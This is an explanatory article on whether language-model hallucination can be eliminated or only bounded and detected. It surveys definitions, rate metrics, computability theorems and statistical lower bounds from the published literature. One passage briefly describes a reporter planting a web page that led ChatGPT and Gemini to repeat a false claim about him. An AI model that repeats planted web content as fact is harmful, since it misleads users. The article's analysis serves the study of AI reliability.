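# Whether hallucination in language models can be eliminated, or only bounded and detected

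## What counts as a hallucination, and what it means to eliminate, bound or detect one

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by the document in the model's prompt. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the prompt is the text that a user or another program gives them. Hallucinations are usually fluent and specific, and their wording seldom distinguishes them from correct answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong.

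Researchers disagree about whether hallucinations can be completely eliminated from language models. Some of the disagreement is mathematical and some concerns measurement, but much of it arises because people use the word "hallucination" for different errors and calculate its rate as different fractions.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. No step in this loop checks the text against a record of the facts.

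The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, a developer adjusts the model's numerical parameters until it predicts a very large body of text well. A model trained only this far is a base model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so a base model learns only from examples of fluent language. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a sentence that begins "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". Such sentences usually continue with a date, so a base model may supply one even if that birthday appears nowhere in its training text.

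Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers use sample conversations and ratings of the model's answers to make it follow instructions, and they can also train it to abstain. An abstention is a reply that gives no definite answer, such as "I don't know".

Many products add retrieval, in which software searches the web or a company's files and places the documents it finds in the prompt. This doesn't change the model's parameters or the loop, but it lets the model draw on text that was absent from its training. A reader can then judge the answer by whether the documents support it, as well as by whether it is true.

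### False statements and unsupported statements

The two standards have separate histories. According to the survey of definitions in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), language researchers first used the word for machine translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence. Researchers on automatic summaries then adopted it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counted a summary as containing a hallucination if any part of it lacked support in the source document, even if that part was true. In one of its examples, a BBC article reported Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election. A model's summary called it the "2016 London mayoral election", which was correct but unsupported by the article. The same summary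 named the candidate as "Zac Goldwin", which was both unsupported and false.

Such true additions were rare in the systems of the time. Maynez and colleagues (2020) had people check summaries of 500 articles and found that over 90% of the material models had added from outside the article was wrong. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) reported in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* that much unsupported content was true. How often unsupported content is also false probably depends on how much a model has learned in training. In the 2020 study, the models with general pretraining had the largest share of true additions.

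A statement can also be false even when a document supports it. Google's *AI Overviews*, a company post from May 2024, discussed the AI summaries that had begun to appear above its search results. When someone asked how many rocks to eat, the summary "faithfully linked" to one of the few web pages on the subject, a piece of satire republished by a geological software firm. Google claimed in the same post that these summaries "generally don't 'hallucinate'", because it had built them to show only information backed up by top web results. That claim is defensible if hallucination means a lack of support, but it is little help to a reader who wanted a true answer.

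Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* describes a more believable falsehood. In 2026, Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, put a page titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his own website, and ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then described him as a talented hot dog eater.

A reply can be a hallucination by one of the two standards and correct by the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a prompt which states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, which contradicts the prompt but is true of the world. They conclude that anyone who counts hallucinations has to specify the reference that settles what is true, which part of it the model can see, and which source prevails when two conflict. Without those details, they argue, it is unclear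 what a claimed 40% cut in hallucinations measures. A tool that summarises contracts would naturally be judged against the contract, mistakes included, and a tool that answers medical questions against current medical knowledge.

Definitions also differ on whether a hedged wrong answer counts as a hallucination. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, would reserve the word for confident errors, so a suitably hedged wrong answer would not count. The question-answering benchmark *HalluScore* (2026) similarly classifies a hesitant wrong answer as an "error" rather than a hallucination. This narrower usage has some merit, since a hedge warns the reader. But a developer could then lower a model's hallucination count by making it hedge more, without reducing the number of false answers. Yona and colleagues recognize this problem and ask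 that hedges track the model's uncertainty about each particular answer. The definition at the start of this section is wider and includes wrong answers even when the model hedges.

### Counting the outcomes

When a question has a single right answer, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or abstain. For example, a model asked 1,000 such questions might give 600 correct answers (C), 300 wrong answers (W) and 100 abstentions (A).

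- The error rate is W / (C + W + A), or 300 out of 1,000, which is 30%.
- Coverage, the share of questions to which the model gives a definite answer, is (C + W) / (C + W + A), or 90%.
- The error rate among answers is W / (C + W), or 300 out of 900, which is 33%.
- The guess rate is W / (W + A), or 300 out of 400, which is 75%. It is the share of the questions the model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

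All four figures accurately describe the same model, and at least two of them are called its hallucination rate. OpenAI equates the error rate with the "rate of hallucination". Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses "hallucination rate" for the guess rate, as defined in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The model in the example therefore has a hallucination rate of 30% by OpenAI's definition and 75% by Artificial Analysis's.

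OpenAI has published the three outcomes for two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The other figures can be calculated from them.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000-question example | 60% | 30% | 10% | 90% | 33% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 48% | 54% | 33% |
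| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | 76% | 99% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. The first two rows come from different questions, so they can't show which model is better, but they do show that the measures can rank models differently. In those rows, gpt-5-thinking-mini has a lower error rate and a much lower guess rate, but the answers it gives are more likely to be wrong.

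Much stronger models show the same spread. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of specialist knowledge without access to documents, Claude Fable 5.2 leads, with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of all questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so its error rate was about 12%. Its guess rate, the share of the questions it didn't answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer, was about 57%. A reader who saw only the guess rate might think the model was one of the worst on the test.

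Which figure matters depends on the use. Someone who will act on whatever the tool says needs both the error rate among answers and the coverage, because a model can lower that error rate by answering fewer questions. The guess rate measures a model's restraint, not how much it knows. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that a model that declines every question has an error rate of zero and a coverage of zero, while its error rate among answers is undefined. Jackson and colleagues calculated that such a model would have ranked fourth of the 36 on their original index.

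Graders also have some latitude. Jackson and colleagues allow a fourth outcome, partly correct, for answers such as "25" where the reference answer is 24.8. Their formula for the guess rate includes these answers in the denominator but doesn't count them as wrong, so a grader who marks answers partly correct instead of wrong produces a lower rate.

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some estimate of its chance of being right. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often it is right. Of all the answers to which it gives 70%, for example, about 70% should be correct. If the model in the example gave each of its 900 answers a probability of two-thirds, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 600 were right, but the probabilities would not help anyone find the 300 that were wrong. Yona and colleagues call the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones discrimination,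 and they regard it as scarcer than calibration.

### Three promises

Eliminating hallucination means that no permitted input will ever produce one. Testing can establish this only if there are few enough permitted inputs to try them all. A model with a true error rate of 0.3% would still have about a 5% chance of answering 1,000 independent questions without a mistake, because 0.997^1000 is roughly 0.05. A perfect score on such a test therefore cannot rule out an error rate just under 0.3%, which would mean close to 3,000 wrong answers over a million questions. A claim of elimination needs a proof that covers every permitted input, and a single counterexample refutes it. The claim must also state what share of inputs the system answers, because a system that always declines would satisfy it.

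A bound is a claim that errors stay below a stated rate on a stated kind of input. A test can be enough to support one if the questions are drawn at random from that kind of input and someone checks the answers. For example, 300 errors in 1,000 answers would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the error rate on similar questions is under 33%, but not that it is under 30%.

A bound on hallucination should state what the error rate is a share of and what kind of question it covers. If wrong answers make up less than 5% of all questions but the model answers only a tenth of them, nearly half of its answers could be wrong. A rate measured on one kind of question also may not carry over to another. Terven and colleagues trained a filter to decide which of a model's answers to release. On the trivia questions they built it for, the error rate among answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%, while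 the share of questions answered rose. On a second set of questions, the filtered model scored worse under their penalty for mistakes than if it had declined every question.

Detection means flagging wrong answers after the model has produced them, with stated rates of missed errors and false alarms. Both rates are necessary because a detector that flags every answer misses no errors but also flags every correct answer. The rates are measured by running the detector on a mix of right and wrong answers that people have already checked.

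Suppose a detector checks the 900 answers in the example, misses 20% of the wrong ones and raises a false alarm on 10% of the right ones. It flags 240 wrong answers and 60 right ones. Of the 600 unflagged answers, 60 are wrong, so a reader who relies only on those faces an error rate of 10% instead of 33%, although the model has made as many mistakes as before. If the operator withholds the flagged answers, they become abstentions. Coverage then drops to 60%, the error rate over all questions drops to 6%, and 60 correct answers are lost.

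Researchers disagree about which of these goals is achievable. Xu and colleagues (2024) hold that elimination is impossible for any computable model. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, accepts their theorem and recommends focusing on detection, mitigation and human oversight. Kalai and Vempala (2024), and later Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, trace some unavoidable errors to the way base models learn from text. OpenAI nonetheless maintains that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Yona and colleagues doubt that models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones well enough to abstain without withholding much correct information. Researchers who work on conformal abstention, a statistical method for deciding when a model should decline to answer, aim to bound wrong answers. Farquhar and colleagues try to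 detect hallucinations by asking a model the same question several times and comparing what the answers mean.

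## The argument that no program can answer every question correctly

The broadest argument that hallucination cannot be eliminated comes from computability theory, the study of which problems a program can solve given unlimited time and memory. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) used it in *Hallucination is Inevitable* to argue that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its design, training data or prompt. Few critics dispute their proof, but there is disagreement over what it implies for the errors that people encounter in practice.

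### A world with one right answer to each question

Nobody has an exact definition of truth for ordinary language, so Xu and colleagues worked in a simplified "formal world". In this world, a question is any finite string of characters, and a function f, called the ground truth, gives each string s exactly one correct answer, f(s). A language model is any total computable function from strings to strings, which means that some program computes its reply to every string and always finishes. Training gives the model correct question-answer pairs one at a time, and h^[i] is the state of model h after i pairs. Since training can go on for any finite time with any finite number of pairs, these models are more powerful than real ones.

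A model hallucinates with respect to f if every one of its states gets at least one string wrong, that is, if for every i there is an s such that h^[i](s) ≠ f(s). This definition applies to the whole model, whereas in everyday use "hallucination" describes a single reply. A model that answered a trillion questions correctly and one wrongly would still count as hallucinating, unless further training made it perfect.

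Xu and colleagues prove three theorems about such models.

- Theorem 1: for any list of models that a program could generate, there is a computable ground truth on which every state of every listed model makes at least one mistake.
- Theorem 2: for any such list, there is also a computable ground truth on which every state of every listed model is wrong on infinitely many questions.
- Theorem 3: for any single computable model, there are computable ground truths that defeat it in both of these ways.

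All current language models run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A program can list all polynomial-time functions, so by Theorem 1 there is a single ground truth that no current model matches on every input.

### The diagonal construction

The proofs use a method that Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. For example, suppose three models, A, B and C, each answer three questions with a number. The ground truth is A's answer to question 1, B's answer to question 2 and C's answer to question 3, each increased by one.

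| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 3 | 7 |
| Model B | 5 | **2** | 7 |
| Model C | 5 | 3 | **6** |
| Ground truth | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Model A is wrong on question 1, B on question 2 and C on question 3. Each model is right on the other two questions, so the construction guarantees only one mistake per model. Xu and colleagues do the same with an infinite table. They merge all the training states of all the models into one list, give each state a row, and change each answer on the diagonal to the next string in a fixed ordering of all strings.

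For Theorem 2, the correct answer to each question has to differ from the answers of all the models listed so far. One way to do this is to add one to the largest of those answers. In the table, the correct answers become 5, 4 and 8. A is now wrong on all three questions, and B is wrong on the second and third. The construction guarantees that C is wrong on the third, and C happens to be wrong on the second as well. In an infinite table, the model in row k is wrong on question k and every question after it.

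Theorem 3 applies the same construction to a list of one model and its training states. The resulting ground truth depends on the model, and because it is computable, some other program matches it on every question. The theorem therefore shows that no model can learn every possible ground truth, but it does not identify a set of questions that no program can answer correctly.

### What the proof assumes

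The model has to answer every question. Since f(s) is the only correct output, "I don't know" is a mistake unless it happens to be f(s). Xu and colleagues discuss this point and accept that a model which never answers never hallucinates. A model may also decline as many questions as it likes before answering one. Once it answers a question from outside its training data, however, they can construct a formal world in which that answer is wrong. (A database that answers only the questions stored in it would escape.)

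The proof also defines the ground truth so that each model gets something wrong. If a model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, the construction can make any other string the correct answer, but the real capital doesn't depend on what the model answers. For a few real questions, the correct answer does depend on the model's answer. A model that must reply yes or no to "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" will be wrong either way. Xu and colleagues reason that the formal world is part of the real one, and told Scientific American, in *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, that every model has "a part of the real world that it cannot learn". The theorems show that such a part exists among all computable functions, but not that it includes questions anyone wants answered.

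Theorem 3 also covers only what a model learns from pairs of questions and answers. Xu and colleagues consider it inapplicable to models that use search engines, calculators or databases, because these supply further information about the ground truth. This exempts many current products, though perhaps not completely. A model with a fixed set of tools is still a program, so the diagonal argument can be repeated to construct a ground truth that the model and its tools get wrong. But someone who knows which ground truth matters can choose a tool that computes it, such as a calculator for sums.

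Finally, the theorems don't establish an error rate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the diagonal argument and concludes from the infinitely many failures that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". That doesn't follow, because infinitely many questions can still make up almost none of the questions people ask.

### The argument from Gödel and the halting problem

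Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) argue in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* that every stage of a model's work, from training to fact-checking, has a non-zero chance of producing a hallucination. They draw on two classic results. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent, explicitly listed set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor refutable. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop.

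In their argument from Gödel, Banerjee and colleagues imagine a model that states that some truths are missing from its own training data. If the statement is false, the model has hallucinated. If it is true, nothing in the training data can verify it, and they count that as a hallucination too. But if a true statement is a hallucination merely because the training data lack it, then a model hallucinates whenever it correctly adds two numbers whose sum never appeared in its training text. The argument also doesn't apply to a model that never makes the statement.

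Banerjee and colleagues are right that no training set contains every truth. Showing this doesn't require Gödel's incompleteness theorems, because a training set is finite and there are infinitely many correct sums. But a model that lacks a fact doesn't have to give a false answer. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, give the example of the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute. A model asked whether it is true can correctly reply that those axioms don't settle it.

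The proof about retrieving facts has a gap. Banerjee and colleagues describe correct retrieval as a machine that accepts only the correct string, and they try to show that no program can recognise such machines. They reason that such a program could also be used to decide whether any machine accepts a given string, which is impossible. But suppose a machine accepts both "Paris" and "Lyon". Because it does not accept only "Paris", their procedure gives the wrong result that it rejects "Paris". Modifying the machine first, so that it rejects everything except "Paris", repairs the proof. Even then, the theorem shows only that no program can recognise correct retrieval in every possible machine. It doesn't show that every machine retrieves the wrong string, and a programmer can easily write one that accepts "Paris" and nothing else.

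Banerjee and colleagues make a similar leap about generating text. They argue that, because of the halting problem, a model cannot determine in advance when it will stop, so it cannot predict its output and "can generate anything at all". Real systems limit the length of a reply, so they always stop. Even without a limit, the conclusion would not follow, because a program that prints only even numbers may run for an unpredictable time without ever printing an odd one. Random sampling is a better reason to expect a non-zero risk of hallucination. Standard models give every token a probability above zero, so software that samples from the full vocabulary could in principle produce any text. This argument does not depend on Gödel's or Turing's results, and it does not apply if the software always picks the most probable token.

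Their claim about fact-checking fails on its own assumptions. They assume that an ideal model exists as a program and that the fact-checker can use it, in which case the checker could discard the original reply and copy the ideal one.

Banerjee and colleagues also gave chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a prompt asking for a five-word sentence preceded by a countdown of the remaining words, extended until no more countdown phrases could be added. Because another phrase can always be added, no finite text completes the task. They took the chatbots' attempts as confirmation that hallucination is unavoidable, but a reply explaining that the task has no end would have been correct.

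### How infinitely many failures can have a tiny probability

Suzuki and colleagues accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it. They allow a question to have several acceptable answers, and they construct a single uncomputable ground truth for which every computable model gets infinitely many questions wrong. They object that the number of questions a model gets wrong is different from the probability that someone will ask one of them.

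Suppose that users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and question i with probability (1/2)^i. In the construction for Theorem 2, the 21st model on the list is wrong on question 21 and on every later question, but it may be right on the first 20. Its failures are infinite in number, and their total probability is

(1/2)^21 + (1/2)^22 + (1/2)^23 + ... = (1/2)^20,

or about one in a million. A model that got only question 1 wrong would have a single failure and an error rate of 50%. If users then changed their habits and asked only questions from 21 onward, the first model would be wrong every time.

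The main theorem in their paper concerns this probability. For any ground truth and any distribution of questions, they show that a training method can bring the chance of a wrong answer as close to zero as one likes, under these conditions:

- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions the model will face later.
- Every training answer is acceptable. Suzuki and colleagues note that it would essentially be enough if the most frequent answer to each question were acceptable.
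- There is enough training data. The amount depends on the distribution, and working it out in advance requires some knowledge of how long the questions tend to be.

The guarantee allows for a small chance that the training sample is unlucky. If the target error rate is 1% and the allowed chance of an unlucky sample is 5%, for example, at least 95% of sufficiently large training sets would produce a model that is wrong on fewer than 1% of questions. Xu and colleagues' result that hallucination cannot be eliminated is therefore compatible with Suzuki and colleagues' bound on how often it occurs, even for the same model.

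The program in the proof memorises the training questions with their answers and returns an empty reply to anything else. This works because questions missing from a large enough sample rarely come up, even taken together. But the method needs an enormous amount of data, because the number of possible strings grows quickly with their length. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows more than 4 × 10^28 strings of up to 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no method avoids this kind of growth in data without assumptions about how language works. With too little data, every training method has some ground truth and some distribution on which its expected error rate is at least one half.

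They offer their theorem as a rebuttal, and it succeeds as one. It does not predict the error rate of any real model, and they don't propose memorisation as a way to build one. They conclude that if hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument. Hallucinations can still cause a lot of trouble, since real training text contains mistakes and people ask about things it doesn't cover.

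Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects to the condition that later questions come from the same distribution as the training data. The future may not resemble the past, as in Bertrand Russell's story of a turkey that expects its daily meal until the day it is slaughtered. Bowen Xu concludes that generalisation errors are inevitable in an open world. The argument shows that past data cannot guarantee future accuracy, which is weaker than showing that a model will make mistakes.

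Bowen Xu, who was not involved in the 2024 paper, also disputes its use of infinity. Real prompts and replies have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them, and a learner with enough data and resources could in theory store every correct answer. This objection to the theorems is fair. With finitely many questions, the diagonal argument still shows that each model on a short list of finished models gets some question wrong, as in the table above, but it doesn't apply to a learner that keeps training until it has memorised everything. In practice, nobody could collect all the answers, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 prompts of just ten tokens.

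### Programs that may decline to answer

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, considers programs that reply to yes-or-no questions with Yes, No or Abstain, where only a wrong Yes or No counts as a hallucination. Without the option to abstain, a program that had to say whether any given program stops on a given input would sometimes be wrong, since otherwise it would solve the halting problem, which has long been known to be impossible. The correct answers to these questions are not designed to defeat a particular model.

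A program that always abstains is never wrong, so Imamura asks how many questions a program can answer without ever making a mistake. In Imamura's terms, a program is sound if every Yes or No it gives is correct. It covers a set of questions if it answers Yes or No to every one of them, whereas measurements of chatbots treat coverage as a percentage.

The limit comes from pairs of sets that no program can separate. A program separates two sets of statements with no member in common if it answers Yes to everything in one and No to everything in the other. Its replies to statements in neither set don't matter. The sets are computably inseparable if no program that always replies can separate them. Some pairs are inseparable even though, for each set, a program running forever could list every member.

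The standard example is the set of statements provable from the axioms of arithmetic and the set refutable from them, assuming the axioms are consistent. Logicians have long known that these sets are inseparable, and Imamura claims no new theorem of computability. The reason resembles the question about answering "no". For any program P that always replies, Gödel's technique produces an arithmetical sentence G that amounts to "P answers No to G". P's run on G is a finite calculation, so the axioms are enough to prove its result.

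- If P answers No, then G is provable and the answer is wrong.
- If P answers Yes, then G is refutable and the answer is wrong.
- If P abstains, then G is refutable, because P did not answer No, and P has left it unanswered.

A program that is never wrong must therefore abstain on G, even though G can be proved or refuted from the axioms. A programmer could add the correct answer to G by hand, but the amended program would have to abstain on a new sentence of the same kind. However many answers the programmer adds, the program will leave some provable or refutable statement unanswered.

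The result depends on the program always replying. A program that didn't have to reply could search through all possible proofs, answering Yes if it found a proof of the statement and No if it found a refutation. It would eventually answer every provable or refutable statement correctly. On the rest it would run forever, and a user still waiting would not know whether an answer was coming. Imamura shows that programs that may run forever face the same obstruction with harder pairs of sets.

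This argument does not establish how often a real model has to abstain. Imamura presents it as a worst-case result and leaves error rates to be measured by experiment.

### Decidable fields and hard problems

The argument does not apply in fields where a program can settle every statement. One is Presburger arithmetic, which has addition of whole numbers but no multiplication. It can express "every number is even or one more than an even number" but not sentences about what a program will answer. A known algorithm determines whether any given statement in it is provable or refutable, so a program that runs this algorithm is never wrong and never has to abstain. Imamura adds that the algorithm's existence is no evidence that a deployed language model will answer such questions correctly.

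Such an algorithm can also be far too slow. Xu and colleagues list Presburger arithmetic among the problems on which time-limited models are prone to hallucinate, because deciding a statement of length n can take at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps for some constant c above zero. If c were 0.1, a statement of 100 symbols could require 2^1024 steps, a number with 309 digits. A program with a deadline would have to guess on some statements or leave them unanswered.

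Other entries on the list rest on an unproved assumption. One is Boolean satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Xu and colleagues' claim that polynomial-time models must fail on it holds only if P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. The conjecture is still open, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in November 2026 in *Another Step Towards Optiland* on the blog Computational Complexity.

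A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was that a restricted form of satisfiability called 3-SAT takes time 2^(cn) for some c above zero, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation*, another of Fortnow's posts, the new algorithm's running time has an exponent that grows in proportion to n log log n / √(log n), which is slower than n. The algorithm still takes more than polynomial time, so the refutation does not affect the entry for satisfiability.

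Hard problems probably account for few of the errors that users notice. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Scientific American that the proof by Xu and colleagues seemed accurate but was too broad to explain particular mistakes, and that models also hallucinate on simple requests. For example, a program could have used a list of abbreviations to answer the question that led chatbots to invent meanings for PGGB.

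## The argument that learning from text makes some errors unavoidable

A base model can make errors even if every statement in its training text is true. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved this for facts that follow no pattern, and Kalai and colleagues later extended the proof. Unlike the diagonal argument, the proof gives a minimum error rate, which depends on how many facts appear only once in the training text. The minimum doesn't apply to every model, and Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable.

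### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that a woman named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. People write sentences like this, so a model that predicts text well should give them some probability. But if the model makes one up, it will almost certainly be false, because the rest of the training text doesn't reveal what a particular person ate. They call such facts arbitrary. The argument doesn't cover systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, because a model can learn the rule behind them.

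The argument uses the Good-Turing estimate to find how often a base model should produce arbitrary statements that were not in its training text. Alan Turing devised the estimate, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. It predicts what share of further text will state new facts by dividing the number of facts that appear exactly once in a sample by the number of items in the sample. Suppose a sample has ten birthday notices, five for Albert Einstein, three for Marie Curie and one each for two obscure people. Two of the ten notices state a fact that appears only once, so an estimated 20% of further notices will be for someone not in the sample. Ten notices are too few for a reliable figure, but the estimate becomes accurate in large samples.

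If 20% of further text would state facts that are not in the training data, a base model that matches the frequencies of real text has to give about 20% of its probability to statements it was not trained on. Its training data doesn't show which of these statements are true, and far more of the possible ones are false than true, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

In this argument, a model is "calibrated" if the statements it produces with a given probability appear in real text with that same probability, on average. This differs from the calibration of a model's confidence in its answers.

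Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds for at least 99% of training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 6.2/√n

The hallucination rate is the share of false statements among those the model produces without a prompt, and n is the number of training items. If the training data is a million posts about lunch, half of which state a fact that appears in no other post, and there are a million plausible falsehoods for every truth, the last two terms are 0.03 and 0.62 percentage points. The hallucination rate is then at least about 49% minus the miscalibration.

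The proof assumes that every training item is true, contains at most one fact and comes independently from a source that never changes. It also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This rules out cases such as a person who eats the same lunch every day, because a model could learn the habit.

More training text lowers the floor on errors only if it repeats facts that previously appeared once. If the set of facts were fixed, enough text would repeat them all and the floor would fall to zero. This is consistent with Suzuki and colleagues' theorem that enough data makes errors rare. But Kalai and Vempala point out that developers delete duplicates from training text, and that in many kinds of data the share of items that appear only once stays constant as the collection grows.

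Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the bound in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, using n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it, and language models that learned from examples in their prompts. They varied how often facts appeared in the data. They also gave some training examples extra weight, which changed the miscalibration without changing the share of facts seen once. The results supported the theory, but experiments on this scale can't establish the minimum hallucination rate for a commercial model.

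### Why generating is harder than judging

Kalai and colleagues reached a more general result by comparing two tasks, generating a valid statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. Any base model can do the second task, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Their bound uses the following terms:

- V is the set of plausible valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in them.
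- p is the distribution of the training text, which contains no errors.
- err is the model's error rate, the probability that it generates a statement in E.
- err_iiv is its misclassification rate on an "is it valid?" test. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution, and the other half are random picks from E. The model counts as judging a statement valid if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
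- δ is the calibration term. It is the difference between how often the model generates statements above that threshold and how often the same statements occur in the training distribution.

For any base model,

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. Each false statement the model accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Accepted false statements therefore add at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

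When the model rejects valid statements, let b be their share of the training text. They then make up b/2 of the test. By the definition of δ, the model must generate statements below the threshold with probability at least b − δ. Each valid statement below the threshold has probability at most 1/|E|, so together they have at most |V|/|E|. The remaining probability, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, falls on errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

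For example, 1,000 people with one birthday each give 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. A model that has learned nothing gives each of the 365,000 statements the same probability. This is below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the model rejects every statement and misclassifies the valid half of the test. Its δ is zero because no statement is above the threshold. The bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the true rate is 364/365, or 99.726%. A model that had memorised all 1,000 birthdays and generated nothing else would classify every statement correctly, and the bound would not imply any minimum error rate.

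The result lets researchers apply what they already know about misclassification. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so base models rarely misspell words. Other mistakes occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. When OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" across ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, counted correctly. A better model can remove errors of this kind, but no model can tell whether a birthday is correct if it is missing from the training text and follows no pattern.

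The bound is only informative if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the training text. If the model generated the statements above the threshold too often or too rarely, multiplying all their probabilities by one factor and rescaling the rest would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the loss as that factor changes, so it is zero once no such adjustment helps. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 support this indirectly, since they concern the model's confidence in the options A to D on multiple-choice questions and not δ itself. That confidence closely matched the model's accuracy before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and less closely afterwards.

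### The birthday example

OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Theorem 2 of OpenAI's preprint applies the bound to questions like this one. Each question has a single correct answer, picked at random and unrelated to the others. Training items pair a question with either its answer or "I don't know", which also counts as valid. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by the number of training items, N. With at least 99% probability,

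err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ).

Suppose there are 100 million training items, and 20 million of them give a birthday that appears nowhere else.

| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 20 million / 100 million | 20.00% |
| Wrong alternatives | 2 / 364 | −0.55% |
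| Sampling allowance | (35 + 6 × 18.42) / 10,000 | −1.46% |
| Floor before calibration | | 17.99% |

The base model's error rate is therefore at least about 18% minus δ. The version that *Nature* published in 2026 includes the same theorem, with identical constants, as Theorem 3. In the proof, Kalai and colleagues get the 35 by rounding up 6 ln 300, which comes from the 99% guarantee. The text of both versions gives a rounder figure of "at least 20%", which leaves out the smaller terms.

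Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound would have been useless here because, with only 364 falsehoods per truth, its third term alone would subtract 82 percentage points.

The new bound also needs a lot of data. With a million training items and the same singleton rate, the sampling allowance rises to 11.8 points and the floor drops to 7.7%. With 100,000 items, there is no floor. The theorem guarantees less about models trained on less text, but this doesn't mean they make fewer errors.

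Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can come close to the lower bound. This model memorises every answer in the training text. On other questions, it abstains as often as abstentions appear in the training text and otherwise picks an answer at random. In the birthday example, its error rate would be at most about 20.1%, so the lowest error rate a perfectly calibrated model can reach is between 18% and 20.1%.

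The singleton rate is a share of all training items, counting repeats, rather than a share of distinct facts. If the training text covers 20 people once and 80 people ten times each, one person in five appears once, but the singleton rate is only 2.4% (20 of 820 items). The 20% in the example is illustrative and was not measured from real training text.

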